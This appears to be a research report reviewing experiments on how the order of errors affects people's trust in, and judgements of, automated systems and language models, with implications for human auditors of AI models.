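The effect of telling auditors to "judge step by step" could therefore depend on what they record at each step. If they restate their verdict on the model after every transcript, the financial and legal experiments suggest a risk that they will give too much weight to the latest transcripts. If they only mark each transcript as a pass or a fail, the experiments on updating do not directly apply, but they may form the final verdict from memory and give too little weight to their own marks.

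### Where the model fails

The model's main weakness is that changing its adjustment weight lets it fit almost any result. Smith expected recency in the full-ratings condition but found no effect, and the single-rating condition showed primacy. Smith then showed that the step-by-step equation could produce all of these outcomes with different weights. The calculation uses the same eight scores as before, from 8 down to 2 or the reverse, and treats the first as the anchor.

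| Weight on each later item | Final rating, good first | Final rating, poor first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.96 | 4.04 | Primacy |
| 0.16 | 5.03 | 4.97 | Almost no effect |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 7.53 | Recency |

The first item accounts for 48% of the final rating with a weight of 0.1, but less than 1% with a weight of 0.5. Running verdicts therefore need not favour late evidence, and an auditor who barely changes the rating after each item could show a primacy effect. But Smith chose these weights to match known results. Researchers can use the equation to predict an order effect only if they can measure the weight in advance.

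The categories are also loose. Hogarth and Einhorn drew the line between short and long series where the existing studies happened to leave a gap. When Greenlees and colleagues found primacy in running verdicts on eight clips, they suggested that viewers might have split each clip into three actions. That would turn a short series of eight items into a long one of 24, for which the model predicts a shift towards primacy. The same problem would arise with AI transcripts. Ten transcripts of 50 turns each could be a short series of 10 complex items or a long series of 500 simpler ones. For an end-of-session verdict, the model predicts recency if they count as 10 items and primacy if they count as 500.

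Studies of final judgements on complex evidence disagree about the effect of order. The model predicts recency, which Highhouse and Gallo found in 1997 when people assessed a job candidate from two role-play exercises, and Costabile and Klein found in 2005 with people acting as jurors. But Kerstholt and Jackson's 1998 trial experiment found primacy when participants judged guilt once at the end, and Qiao and Lagnado found no effect when evidence came in blocks. The studies differed in many ways, so any one result might have a good explanation. Together, they don't allow an audit team to reliably predict which way an end-of-session verdict will lean.

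Studies disagree on whether experience reduces order effects. Hogarth and Einhorn reasoned that a task is less complex for people who know it well, so novices should show more recency. Two studies of financial auditors in the early 1990s found this pattern. However, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* that order affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were swayed instead by what the client wanted. An AI lab should not assume that its senior auditors are unaffected by order.

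Military studies conflict as well. In 1993 Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick asked trained US Army air defence personnel to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile as information came in. They found recency, which was stronger among enlisted personnel than among officers when participants updated step by step. Patriot air defence officers, who operate a missile system, showed primacy instead. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the model's prediction applies when people estimate a probability after each piece of information. This report calls that a running verdict, so the Patriot result contradicts the model where it is usually most successful.

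Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005) describe a similarly mixed record in their review of accounting research, *Belief Revision in Accounting*. They point out that most studies change one feature of the task at a time and ignore how the features interact. This is a serious gap because the model's predictions are mostly about how features combine, as when people see a long series of complex items and judge them at the end.

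A recent experiment challenges the idea of the anchor. The model assumes that the current belief contains everything a person has taken from the earlier evidence. Two people whose belief is 0.7 should therefore react the same way to the same new item, however they reached that belief. Sarnoff (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* by asking people to guess which of two hidden states was true. They saw four signals, each more likely under one state than the other, and gave a probability after each. In a separate task, the same people were given a starting probability and updated it after a single signal.

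Their answers differed between the tasks even when the starting probability and the new signal were the same. Most people gave more extreme answers, by as much as 15 percentage points, when they had built up the belief themselves. They gave more weight to signals that agreed with earlier ones and less to a signal that conflicted. Sarnoff's evidence suggests that people consider the sequence as a whole, which a single running number cannot represent.

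Sarnoff also found that when three signals pointed one way and one pointed the other, only a quarter to a third of participants showed an order effect. Their final belief was 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting signal came last. If it came earlier, its exact position made almost no difference, because these participants swung back as soon as they saw a signal pointing the other way.

If auditors behave in the same way, a failure in the last transcript could count against the system far more than a failure in the one before it. The average effect would also be misleading, because an order effect of 10 points across an audit team might mean that every auditor moves by 10 points, or that one in three moves by 30 and the others do not move. In the second case, the verdict of a team of three could depend on whether that one auditor saw the failure last.

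## How early errors affect trust in an automated system

Researchers have also shown different people the same correct and incorrect outputs from automated systems in different orders. These experiments resemble an audit more closely than those in which people rate strangers or frisbee players. But they measure three different things, and an early error can change one without changing the others.

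Trust is how strongly a person says they believe a system will perform well. Reliance is how much they act on its output, for example by accepting its answer over their own. Estimated accuracy is how often they think it is right. A lost driver may rely on a navigation app without trusting it. A doctor may correctly estimate that a tool is right 95% of the time and still distrust it because its errors are dangerous. In an audit, an estimated error rate is a judgment of accuracy, while a pass or fail verdict is closer to one of trust. Reliance matters mostly during the audit, when the auditor decides whether to check an output or accept it.

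### Experts and novices judging an insect classifier

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, asked people to review 40 photographs of insects and related animals, each with a label presented as an image classifier's output. An entomologist on the research team had written the labels, 19 correct and 21 wrong. A highlighted area on each photograph served as an explanation of the label. Participants saw either all the correct labels first or all the wrong ones first.

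The researchers analysed results from 111 people: 55 with at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and 56 novices who knew little or nothing about it. In a single session, participants rated their confidence in each label and, after every five photographs, their trust in the system from 1 to 7. At the end, they estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage and completed a longer questionnaire about trust.

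Order strongly affected the trained people's judgments. Those who saw the errors first reported less trust, averaged over the eight ratings, than any other group. They also estimated the system's accuracy to be lower than the trained people who saw the correct labels first did. The test statistics imply a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations (the typical spread of answers within a group). Novices' trust did not differ significantly between the two orders, and in both they overestimated the accuracy of the system, which was wrong more often than right.

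The gap in average trust among trained people was even larger, at about 1.8 standard deviations, but it is weaker evidence of bias because the two groups, like the two auditors in the opening example, should have disagreed along the way even without bias. The table shows how large that disagreement should have been under Bayes' rule with the same uniform prior.

| Photographs seen | Estimated accuracy, correct labels first | Estimated accuracy, wrong labels first |
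|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 14% |
| 20 | 91% | 5% |
| 40 | 48% | 48% |
| Average over all eight ratings | 75% | 21% |

A person with no order bias would therefore average 75% in one order and 21% in the other. Only judgements made after the fortieth photograph can show that order distorted the result. The trained participants estimated accuracy after that point, and their estimates differed clearly between the two orders. The effect of order on the final trust questionnaire was less certain. Across all participants it had a p-value of 0.055, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and it did not differ significantly between experts and novices.

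Under Bayes' rule, the estimate falls by 38 points between the first and last ratings when the correct labels come first, and rises by 33 when the errors come first. Among the trained participants, trust fell sharply in the first case but rose only slightly in the second. Although the last 19 labels were all correct, only 8 of the 27 trained participants who saw the errors first said their trust had risen. Another 11 said they did not trust the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen. Of the 28 who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust had started high and then dropped.

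One trained participant noticed that the labels had become much more accurate but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous". This distrust is defensible, since a classifier that is wrong half the time deserves little trust whatever the order of its errors. The gap between the two groups' estimates of accuracy is harder to defend, because both groups had seen the same 19 correct labels. Even if participants thought the system was changing, that would not explain the gap, because a system whose errors all came first would have seemed to be improving, which should have raised the estimates rather than lowered them.

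The novices' results show that a verdict can be wrong even when order does not affect it. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices could not recognise the errors, in which case the position of the errors would hardly matter. An auditor who reviews medical or legal outputs without the relevant training might also fail to recognise errors. If two such auditors see the outputs in different orders and reach the same verdict, both may have missed the failures.

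The result fits the belief-adjustment model, which predicts a shift towards primacy in long series of simple items. But few audits would show 21 failures in a row and then 19 successes, as this study did, and a more mixed order would probably produce a smaller effect.

### Better error-catching with a worse verdict

A second experiment used a working model instead of prepared labels. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave 110 university students a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. The students used it to decide whether the staff in 30 videos had followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified. One group started with the rules the tool handled poorly, and the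 other with the rules it handled well.

About half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's results, including the video segments it had used and its confidence in what it had detected. Afterwards, all participants estimated how accurately the tool detected things such as carrots and pineapples.

The table gives the effects of seeing the weaknesses first. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that order explains, after excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis.

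| Outcome | Effect of meeting the weaknesses first | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the kitchen rules | Fewer | 0.058 |
| Estimated accuracy on the tool's strengths | Underestimated | 0.056 |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower | 0.036 |
| Estimated accuracy on the tool's weaknesses | No significant difference | Not given |

These effects are moderate. A value of 0.058 here means the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation, much less than the trained groups did in the insect experiment.

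Explanations did not significantly change the number of wrong answers or the estimates of accuracy, and the order effects on both remained. Explanations did make people more confident when predicting which video frames the tool would match to a search. This extra confidence was unjustified, because people got about 60% of these predictions right with or without explanations.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues argue that participants who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves. This is plausible, but the evidence about reliance is indirect. Order had no detectable effect on how many searches participants made. Those who saw the weaknesses first reported using the explanations less, but the analysis treated each person's ratings of three kinds of explanation as if they came from three people, which makes the result look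 more certain than it is.

Fatigue could also explain the difference in wrong answers. Participants who started with the tool's weaknesses dealt with the rules that needed the most checking while they were fresh. Those who started with its strengths reached the same rules later, when they may have been less careful.

Whatever the cause, the same order led to better work and a worse judgement of the tool. The same could happen in an audit. If a model writes reliable code but often invents citations, an auditor who starts with the citations may become suspicious, check everything more closely and catch more failures overall. That suspicion could also lead the auditor to report that the code is less reliable than it is, so a high detection rate doesn't guarantee an accurate verdict.

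The researchers recognise that people who design AI tools face this trade-off. They suggest that training could start by showing mainly a system's strengths, with occasional errors and an explanation of why each one happened. This idea is reasonable, but they did not test it.

### How long an early error reduces reliance

*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) examined how much people relied on a predictive algorithm after it made a substantial error. In two experiments, an error soon after people started using the algorithm caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while an error after extended use caused a smaller, temporary drop. Timing had no significant effect when users had more control over how to use the predictions.

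In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 participants evaluate 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving advice from an AI system. Participants' reliance on the advice fell significantly after an early error but not after a late one, and it then recovered. Their self-reported trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly returned.

A sharper drop in trust straight after an early error is not necessarily a bias. Suppose a system makes one error in 14 cases, and a user updates by Bayes' rule from the same starting point as before.

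| Position of the error | Estimated accuracy just before it | Just after it | After all 14 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second case | 67% | 50% | 88% |
| Thirteenth case | 93% | 87% | 88% |

If people learn sensibly from a system's errors, an early error should reduce their trust more than a later one, but the difference should not last. The temporary drop that Kahr and colleagues report looks roughly like this kind of learning, so the lasting drop that Kim and colleagues report is better evidence of primacy.

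The difference in control might explain why only one of the early errors had lasting effects. In the legal experiment, participants formed their own opinion before seeing the advice, so they could decide case by case how far to change it. Kim and colleagues found that control removed the effect of timing, and control may also have helped reliance recover in the legal experiment. But the two studies also differed in their tasks and errors, so this is only a guess.

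These results matter most for auditors when they use an AI grader. If the grader wrongly flags several harmless transcripts early on, the auditor may start to dismiss its flags, including later correct ones. The grader's early errors would then affect the verdict on the model under audit. An auditor who reads each transcript before seeing the grader's label would have more control, much like the participants in the legal experiment.

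### Trust over several sessions

An audit may last several days, which gives early impressions time to fade or settle. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants completed two tasks on a housing website, where only one of 12 houses met all the requirements. They could search by hand or ask a recommendation system for help. Within a session, the system's advice was either right for both tasks or wrong for both.

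The researchers tested all eight possible sequences of three sessions, each either good (the system was right) or bad (it was wrong), with 24 to 26 people per sequence, and measured trust after every session. Average trust across the three sessions was higher among people whose only good session came first than among those whose only good session came last. People with one good session followed by two bad ones reported about as much trust as people with one bad session followed by two good ones. The researchers took this as further evidence that first impressions matter and that later good sessions do little to make up for a bad start.

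Average trust is again a poor test of bias, because an unbiased person would show much the same pattern. The next table applies Bayes' rule to the two pieces of advice in each session.

| Advice in the three sessions | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, wrong | 75% | 50% | 38% | 54% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 25% | 17% | 38% | 26% |
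| Wrong, right, right | 25% | 50% | 63% | 46% |
| Right, right, wrong | 75% | 83% | 63% | 74% |

Someone whose only good session came first would average 54%, compared with 26% for someone whose only good session came last, even though both would finish at 38%. The average would also be slightly higher after one good session and two bad ones than after one bad session and two good ones. The findings therefore do not require first impressions to have any special influence.

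Bayes' rule predicts a 28-point gap between the last two sequences in the table, but Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Some participants may have based their ratings mainly on the latest session, although the groups were too small to be sure.

The study gives clearer evidence that trust can recover from a bad start. When a bad first session was followed by two good ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third.

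Reliance followed a different pattern, probably because participants could check a suggested house against the requirements before submitting it. Among people who had two good sessions and then a bad one, 72% still asked the system for advice on the final task, but the advice was bad and only 11% of those who asked submitted the suggested house.

One group received bad advice in the first two sessions and good advice in the third. On the two tasks in the third session, 67% and 73% of those who looked at the advice submitted it. Yet the group's average trust over the three sessions was not significantly higher than that of people who received bad advice throughout. When people can check each output, their reliance may depend more on the output in front of them than on their general opinion of the system.

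### Reliance on language models today

The classifiers and recommendation systems in these experiments are older forms of AI that each did one narrow job, whereas a current language model can give advice on almost any subject and argue for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied repeated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both, but the study is recent evidence on how people respond to language models.

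Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. The table shows this measure of reliance for the first three experiments.

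| Experiment | Told the correct answer each time? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

People learned to rely less on a bad assistant only when they found out whether its advice had been right. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on reliance in the fifth conversation. The bad assistant's apparent advantage in the last row (48% against 38%) was not statistically significant.

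Experiment 3 provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. It ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk them out of a firm, correct belief. This explains why people switched answers less often than in the first two experiments, which ended with a question they were unsure about.

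Reliance was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave feedback, people who disagreed with the assistant in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. The assistant's rate was 90% after it had given four correct answers, which was not a significant rise, and 55% after a mixed record.

Jones, Wong and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained". Their evidence measures reliance rather than trust, and the conclusion is slightly too strong even as a claim about reliance. The assistant argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last ones, which inflated the starting figure. In an exploratory comparison that corrected for this, a good record raised reliance from 74% to 90%.

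The study also shows that the three kinds of judgement can diverge widely. In the first experiment, people rated the reliability of the assistant that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% still adopted its answer in the final conversation. In the second experiment, where participants received no feedback, they correctly sensed that the bad assistant had made more errors than the good one but followed both equally often.

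People's responses to individual answers similarly differed from their overall judgement of the assistant. In the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the assistant during the first four conversations adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They could sometimes resist a false answer, but this did not make them more sceptical of the assistant afterwards. The researchers suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. An auditor who suspects that several outputs are wrong, but cannot confirm it, might likewise give the model a better verdict than those suspicions justify.

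None of the four experiments compared early errors with late ones, so they do not show how strong an order effect would be. They do suggest that early errors will reduce reliance on a language model only if people learn that they are errors. The novices in the insect experiment did not know enough to recognize the errors themselves, and nobody pointed errors out to participants who received no feedback. An auditor with an answer key could recognize early errors much more easily than one who has to judge open-ended transcripts alone.

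Unlike these participants, auditors look for faults as part of their job, and they usually read outputs that aren't meant to change their minds about a question. Participants in the first three experiments were also students with no financial reward for being right. Auditors may therefore start out less willing to accept a model's outputs.

Even people who learn about every error may adjust their reliance too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to produce diagrams, including one, three or five errors. Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with each success earning $0.50. The average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

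If participants had expected the same error rate to continue and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a difference of $0.20. The actual difference was only $0.06. This comparison is rough because success on the new diagrams also depended on the instructions participants wrote for the tool.

The same experiment could be used to compare early and late errors with a generative model. Some people saw the diagrams in order from easy to hard, and others from hard to easy. The errors were always at one end of the range, so some people saw them at the start and others at the end. Anthis and colleagues did not report this comparison separately, but they have published their data. Any order effect might be small, because the summary gave everyone the error rate just before they bid.

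## When late errors do more damage than early ones

Early errors did more lasting harm in the insect-classifier and predictive-algorithm experiments. In other experiments, people judged a system more harshly when it failed near the end. One of these is small but directly relevant to audits, because participants scored every item and order still changed their overall judgement.

### Six videos of a robot

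Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The robot delivered all the parts in two videos, some in two, and none in two. One group saw the failures first and the successes last, another saw the opposite order, and a third saw the failures in the middle.

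After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had performed in it. After the sixth, they played a brief memory game before rating the robot overall, so that they would have to recall its performance. The analysis covered 53 people, or about 18 per group. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Failures first | Failures in the middle | Failures last |
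|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six item scores | 3.46 | 3.73 | 3.61 |
| A similar question about the robot overall | 3.44 | 3.56 | 2.18 |
| Recalled competence (seven questions) | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.01 |
| Trust (four questions) | 3.68 | 3.65 | 2.59 |

Average item scores did not differ significantly between the groups. On each of the other three measures, people who saw the failures last gave significantly lower ratings than either other group.

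Scoring every item did not stop the order of the failures from affecting participants' overall judgement. The robot's average score was almost the same in every order, but participants who saw the failures last then recalled it as much less competent than their scores implied. McAndrew's participants, who marked 30 answers and then estimated the total, made a similar mistake in the opposite direction. In both experiments, people seem to have formed their overall judgement without adding up their scores. An audit team that averaged the item scores from the robot experiment would have reached nearly the same result whatever the order.

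Perhaps only late failures carry extra weight. If late successes did too, people who saw the successes last should have rated the robot above the average of their own item scores, but the two figures were almost identical (3.44 and 3.46). Luebbers and colleagues cite a study of imaginary hotel stays in which bad events affected satisfaction more when they came late, and good events when they came early.

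Alternatively, everyone may have become harsher when looking back. The final question was whether the robot was competent at completing its tasks, and it had fully completed only two of six. A general drop of 0.7 points, combined with a recency effect of 0.7 points in either direction, would produce almost no change for people who saw the failures first and a drop of 1.4 for those who saw them last. Those were the observed changes, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

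The results also resemble the peak-end effect, the tendency to remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Luebbers and colleagues describe this effect but did not test it. Suppose a failure scores 1, a success scores 7, and the failures are the most intense moments. The average of the peak and the end is 1 when the failures come last and 4 in both other orders. The real ratings were less extreme, but they too were low in one group and about equal in the other two. If this explanation is right, a failure does the most damage when it is both the worst thing an auditor sees and the last.

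Some of the lost trust may have been reasonable. A robot arm can wear out or slip out of adjustment, so someone who watches it get steadily worse has reason to expect more failures. That reasoning wouldn't apply to independent outputs from an unchanging AI model. The belief-adjustment model doesn't readily explain the result, since it predicts primacy when people see a short series of simple items and give their judgment at the end.

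### One error in fourteen images

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that was nearly always right. The 364 participants imagined themselves as either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person reviewed 14 images labeled by an AI classifier. For each image, they said whether they agreed with the label and then saw the correct answer.

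The classifier made either no errors or one false alarm, in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came first, last or at a random point in between. The researchers had asked 117 other people which false alarms were severe and which were mild. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

| Type of error | Error first | Error last | Error at a random point | No error |
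|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error at the end. Across severe and mild errors together, though, average trust was only slightly lower when the error came last (3.01) than when it came first (3.11). That gap of 0.10 could easily be chance, because the two groups in the "no error" column differed by more (3.40 and 3.26), although neither saw the classifier make a mistake.

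The effect of timing was significant in the main analysis, with a p-value below 0.001. That analysis included the people who saw no error, so its result partly reflects the expected finding that errors reduce trust. When Freel and colleagues left those people out, the p-value for timing rose to 0.047. The evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors also weakened, to a p-value of 0.08.

All the significant contrasts between individual groups were in the military scenario, and each compared a severe error at the end with a mild error or no error. None of them compared a severe error at the end with a severe error at the start, the comparison that would show an order effect.

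That gap was 0.26 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. With roughly 45 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about half a point. A severe error probably does somewhat more harm at the end than at the start, and the position of a mild error seems to make little difference. Freel and colleagues' conclusion that late severe errors "profoundly erode trust" is stronger than the experiment supports.

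Participants' comments suggest why an early error might do less harm. One person who saw the classifier get the first image wrong said it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Others, particularly in the military scenario, stayed wary even after 13 correct labels. Participants who saw the error on the last image had no chance to change their minds before rating the classifier.

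### Trust during a session and trust at the end

*When the AI is wrong*, a 2025 student project by Mesters, found a similar pattern in data from 197 people working in a simulated chemical plant. Participants estimated how much of an image was orange, which represented the amount of a reactive substance in a container, then saw an AI assistant's recommendation and gave a final estimate. One recommendation in ten was faulty, and the error came either early or late.

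Participants in Mesters's study rated the assistant as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, the opposite of what Mesters expected. How closely they followed its recommendations did not differ significantly between the groups. Mesters suggests that most participants may not have noticed the errors. That could explain the lack of a significant difference in reliance, but not the difference in trust, because the timing of an error shouldn't matter to people who missed it. If Mesters is right, the difference in trust must have come from the participants who did notice.

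Research on robots shows how much the timing of the question can matter. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose self-steering sometimes became unreliable. Participants could let the robot drive or share control with it. Drops in reliability affected both how much they trusted the robot and when they switched modes.

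Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), reanalysed the data. The robot had driven through a slalom course, and participants heard a warning after each wrong turn. They were slower to respond to these warnings when the unreliable period came near the start. The finding is tentative, because only 39 of the 400 changes of mode followed a warning, but it suggests that an early fault doesn't always provoke a strong reaction. People new to a system may not yet know what normal performance looks like.

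In the same data, among people who changed modes after a warning, those who had ignored more warnings beforehand reported less trust in the robot but relied on it more, letting it drive itself for more of the run. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to tell the robot's mistakes from their own and so chose the easier way to drive.

In the later *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues also measured trust while the robot was moving. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but ratings at the end of the run did not show this loss. According to Luebbers and colleagues, trust fell sharply after a drop in reliability and then rose slowly as the robot performed well.

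If trust usually behaves like this, researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same people by measuring their trust at different times. Suppose an error on the second of 14 outputs lowers someone's trust by 1.5 points, an error on the thirteenth lowers it by 1 point, and every three correct outputs restore half of the trust still missing.

| When the researcher measures trust | Loss from the early error | Loss from the late error |
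|---|---|---|
| Just after the error | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Once, after all 14 outputs | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| After every output, then averaged | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A researcher who asked for a rating just after the error, or averaged all the ratings, would conclude that early errors do more harm, while one who asked only at the end would conclude that late errors do. The numbers are invented, but Desai and colleagues did find a sharp fall followed by a slow recovery.

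This probably explains part of the conflict between the experiments, but not all of it, because the trained participants in the insect experiment showed primacy even in their final estimates of accuracy.

### Why the experiments disagree

Work on household robots makes the conflict harder to resolve. *A matter of consequences* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that errors damaged trust most when they were severe and came at the beginning. It covers one study with 154 people and a virtual robot, and another in which six people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Freel and colleagues also studied severe errors, but found the lowest trust when the error came last.

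The number of errors may be part of the reason. An earlier paper by the same group, *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust* (2017), describes a storyboard of ten household tasks, of which the robot performed only four correctly in the versions with errors. Participants then faced an imaginary emergency that tested whether they trusted it. People have much more reason to settle on a bad opinion early when a system keeps making mistakes, as this robot and the insect classifier did, than when it makes a single mistake in 14 images. However, Kim, Yang and Zhang found a lasting loss of reliance after one substantial early error, so the number of errors can't be the whole explanation.

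The table below lists the most plausible causes of the disagreement. A cause counts as isolated if an experiment varied both the cause and the position of the errors while keeping the rest of the task much the same. Otherwise, the cause is only inferred from comparing different experiments.

| Possible cause | How it might change the order effect | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people give the judgement | Ratings during a session show the harm from early errors, while a final rating may miss it | Desai and colleagues compared ratings during and after a run | Isolated, for robots |
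| Severity of the errors | Position may matter more when an error is severe | Freel and colleagues varied severity and position together | Isolated, but the evidence is weak |
| Number of errors | Many early errors may fix a bad impression that one error would not | Anthis and colleagues varied the number, but did not report the effect of position | Inferred |
| Expertise | Order may matter only to people who can recognise the errors | Nourani and colleagues compared trained people with novices | Isolated, though without random assignment |
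| Feedback | People who learn the right answer cannot overlook a late error | Jones, Wong and colleagues varied feedback, but not position | Inferred |
| Time left for recovery | Correct outputs after an early error may restore trust | Kahr and colleagues observed recovery, but did not vary the time for it separately | Inferred |
| Control over the system's advice | People who can decide how to use the advice may react less to early errors | Kim and colleagues found no significant timing effect when users had more control | Isolated |

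The timing of the judgement has the best support, since Desai and colleagues saw the difference within a single experiment. Luebbers and colleagues' results also support it, because order affected recall but not the average of the scores participants gave along the way.

Recovery time is hard to test on its own because it depends on where the error falls. An error on the last item leaves no later items to restore trust. Researchers could separate recovery time from position by showing everyone the error last and giving half of them unrelated work before the final rating. The memory game in the robot-arm experiment was a short break of this kind, and late failures still lowered the robot's rating. That suggests the effect was more than a momentary shock, but a break of a few minutes can't show whether it would last overnight.

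*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who learned the outcomes generally trusted an AI system more as they saw it perform well. However, if they had trusted the system and it did worse than they would have done themselves, they trusted it less on the next task. This analysis was exploratory and did not compare early errors with late ones, but it suggests that feedback can help people regain trust after an early error and lead them to lose trust after a late one.

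Severity is the most confusing entry in the table. Freel and colleagues found that trust fell most after severe errors at the end, while Rossi and colleagues found that it fell most after severe errors at the beginning. Both may be right for the tasks they studied. People can infer little about the next image in a set from a false alarm on an earlier one, whereas a household robot that does something dangerous on its first day may seem too unsafe to have in the house at all.

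### An audit of a frontier model

No published experiment appears to have varied the order of items for people auditing a frontier AI model. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) randomised the order of 30 research proposals, but the judges were language models. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) examined anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a reference value, in people who rated chatbot output, and did not vary the order of the items.

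The closest evidence from people rating language models comes from *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), in which workers rated a chatbot's replies turn by turn and then the whole conversation. Their ratings of later turns were generally more closely related to their final rating than their ratings of earlier turns were, which the researchers describe as a possible recency bias. But the researchers did not vary the order of the turns. A late reply may also reveal more about the chatbot, such as whether it has kept track of what the user said earlier, so giving it more weight could be reasonable.

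Any prediction for a real audit therefore has to be based on the causes in the table. In such an audit, an expert might read 50 transcripts from a frontier model, one or two of which contain a severe failure. The expert isn't always sure what counts as a failure and makes only one overall judgement, a pass or fail at the end.

Audits end in a single verdict, and severe failures are rare. Both features suggest that a late failure would hurt a model's verdict more than an early one, as in the experiment by Freel and colleagues. Suppose auditors differed from one another as much as the participants in that experiment did, and half of them passed a model whose severe failure came first. If the effect were also the same size, only about a third would pass it if the failure came last. That would be a serious problem for an audit, but the estimate is very uncertain, and the real effect could be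 close to zero.

Expertise may instead make early errors more damaging, since they influenced the trained participants in the insect experiment most. But an expert who finds one failure in 50 transcripts has much less reason than those participants did to form a bad opinion at the start. Experts who remember that the model doesn't change should also be less likely than the robot's audience to treat a late failure as a sign of decline.

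The direction of the bias is even harder to predict when auditors are unsure what counts as a failure. Freel's participants learned the right answer after every image, so they could not miss an error at the end. Auditors who read an ambiguous transcript last may dismiss it, or may treat it as a failure because of what they read earlier.

People who can't check a result may also give too much weight to mistakes they can see. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some versions initially missed a problem. People trusted the adviser less after seeing the mistake, even though every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The experiment concerned a human's errors and did not vary their timing, so it is only indirect evidence. If auditors react the same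 way, an agent's obvious mistake could affect the verdict more than a subtle, more dangerous one, and the position of the obvious mistake would matter more too.

Some failures are serious enough to settle the verdict wherever they appear. If the auditors have agreed beforehand to fail any model that attacks a real person's computer, the order of errors can have little effect on the result once they have found such an attack. Order can affect the verdict most in borderline cases, where auditors must weigh a few worrying transcripts against many good ones.

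This evidence doesn't show whether an early or a late failure would do more harm in such an audit. How often this would matter depends on how the team orders the transcripts. If the order is random and one of 50 transcripts contains a failure, there is a 10% chance that it is among the last five. With three failures, there is about a 28% chance that at least one is. A recency effect confined to the last few transcripts would therefore not affect most sessions.

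An audit's plan may influence when auditors see errors. A team that starts with routine requests and moves on to stronger attacks will tend to find failures late, while a team that starts with the transcripts an AI grader marked as most suspicious will tend to find them early. If every auditor follows the same plan, their verdicts may all be biased in the same direction, and adding more auditors will not cancel the bias.

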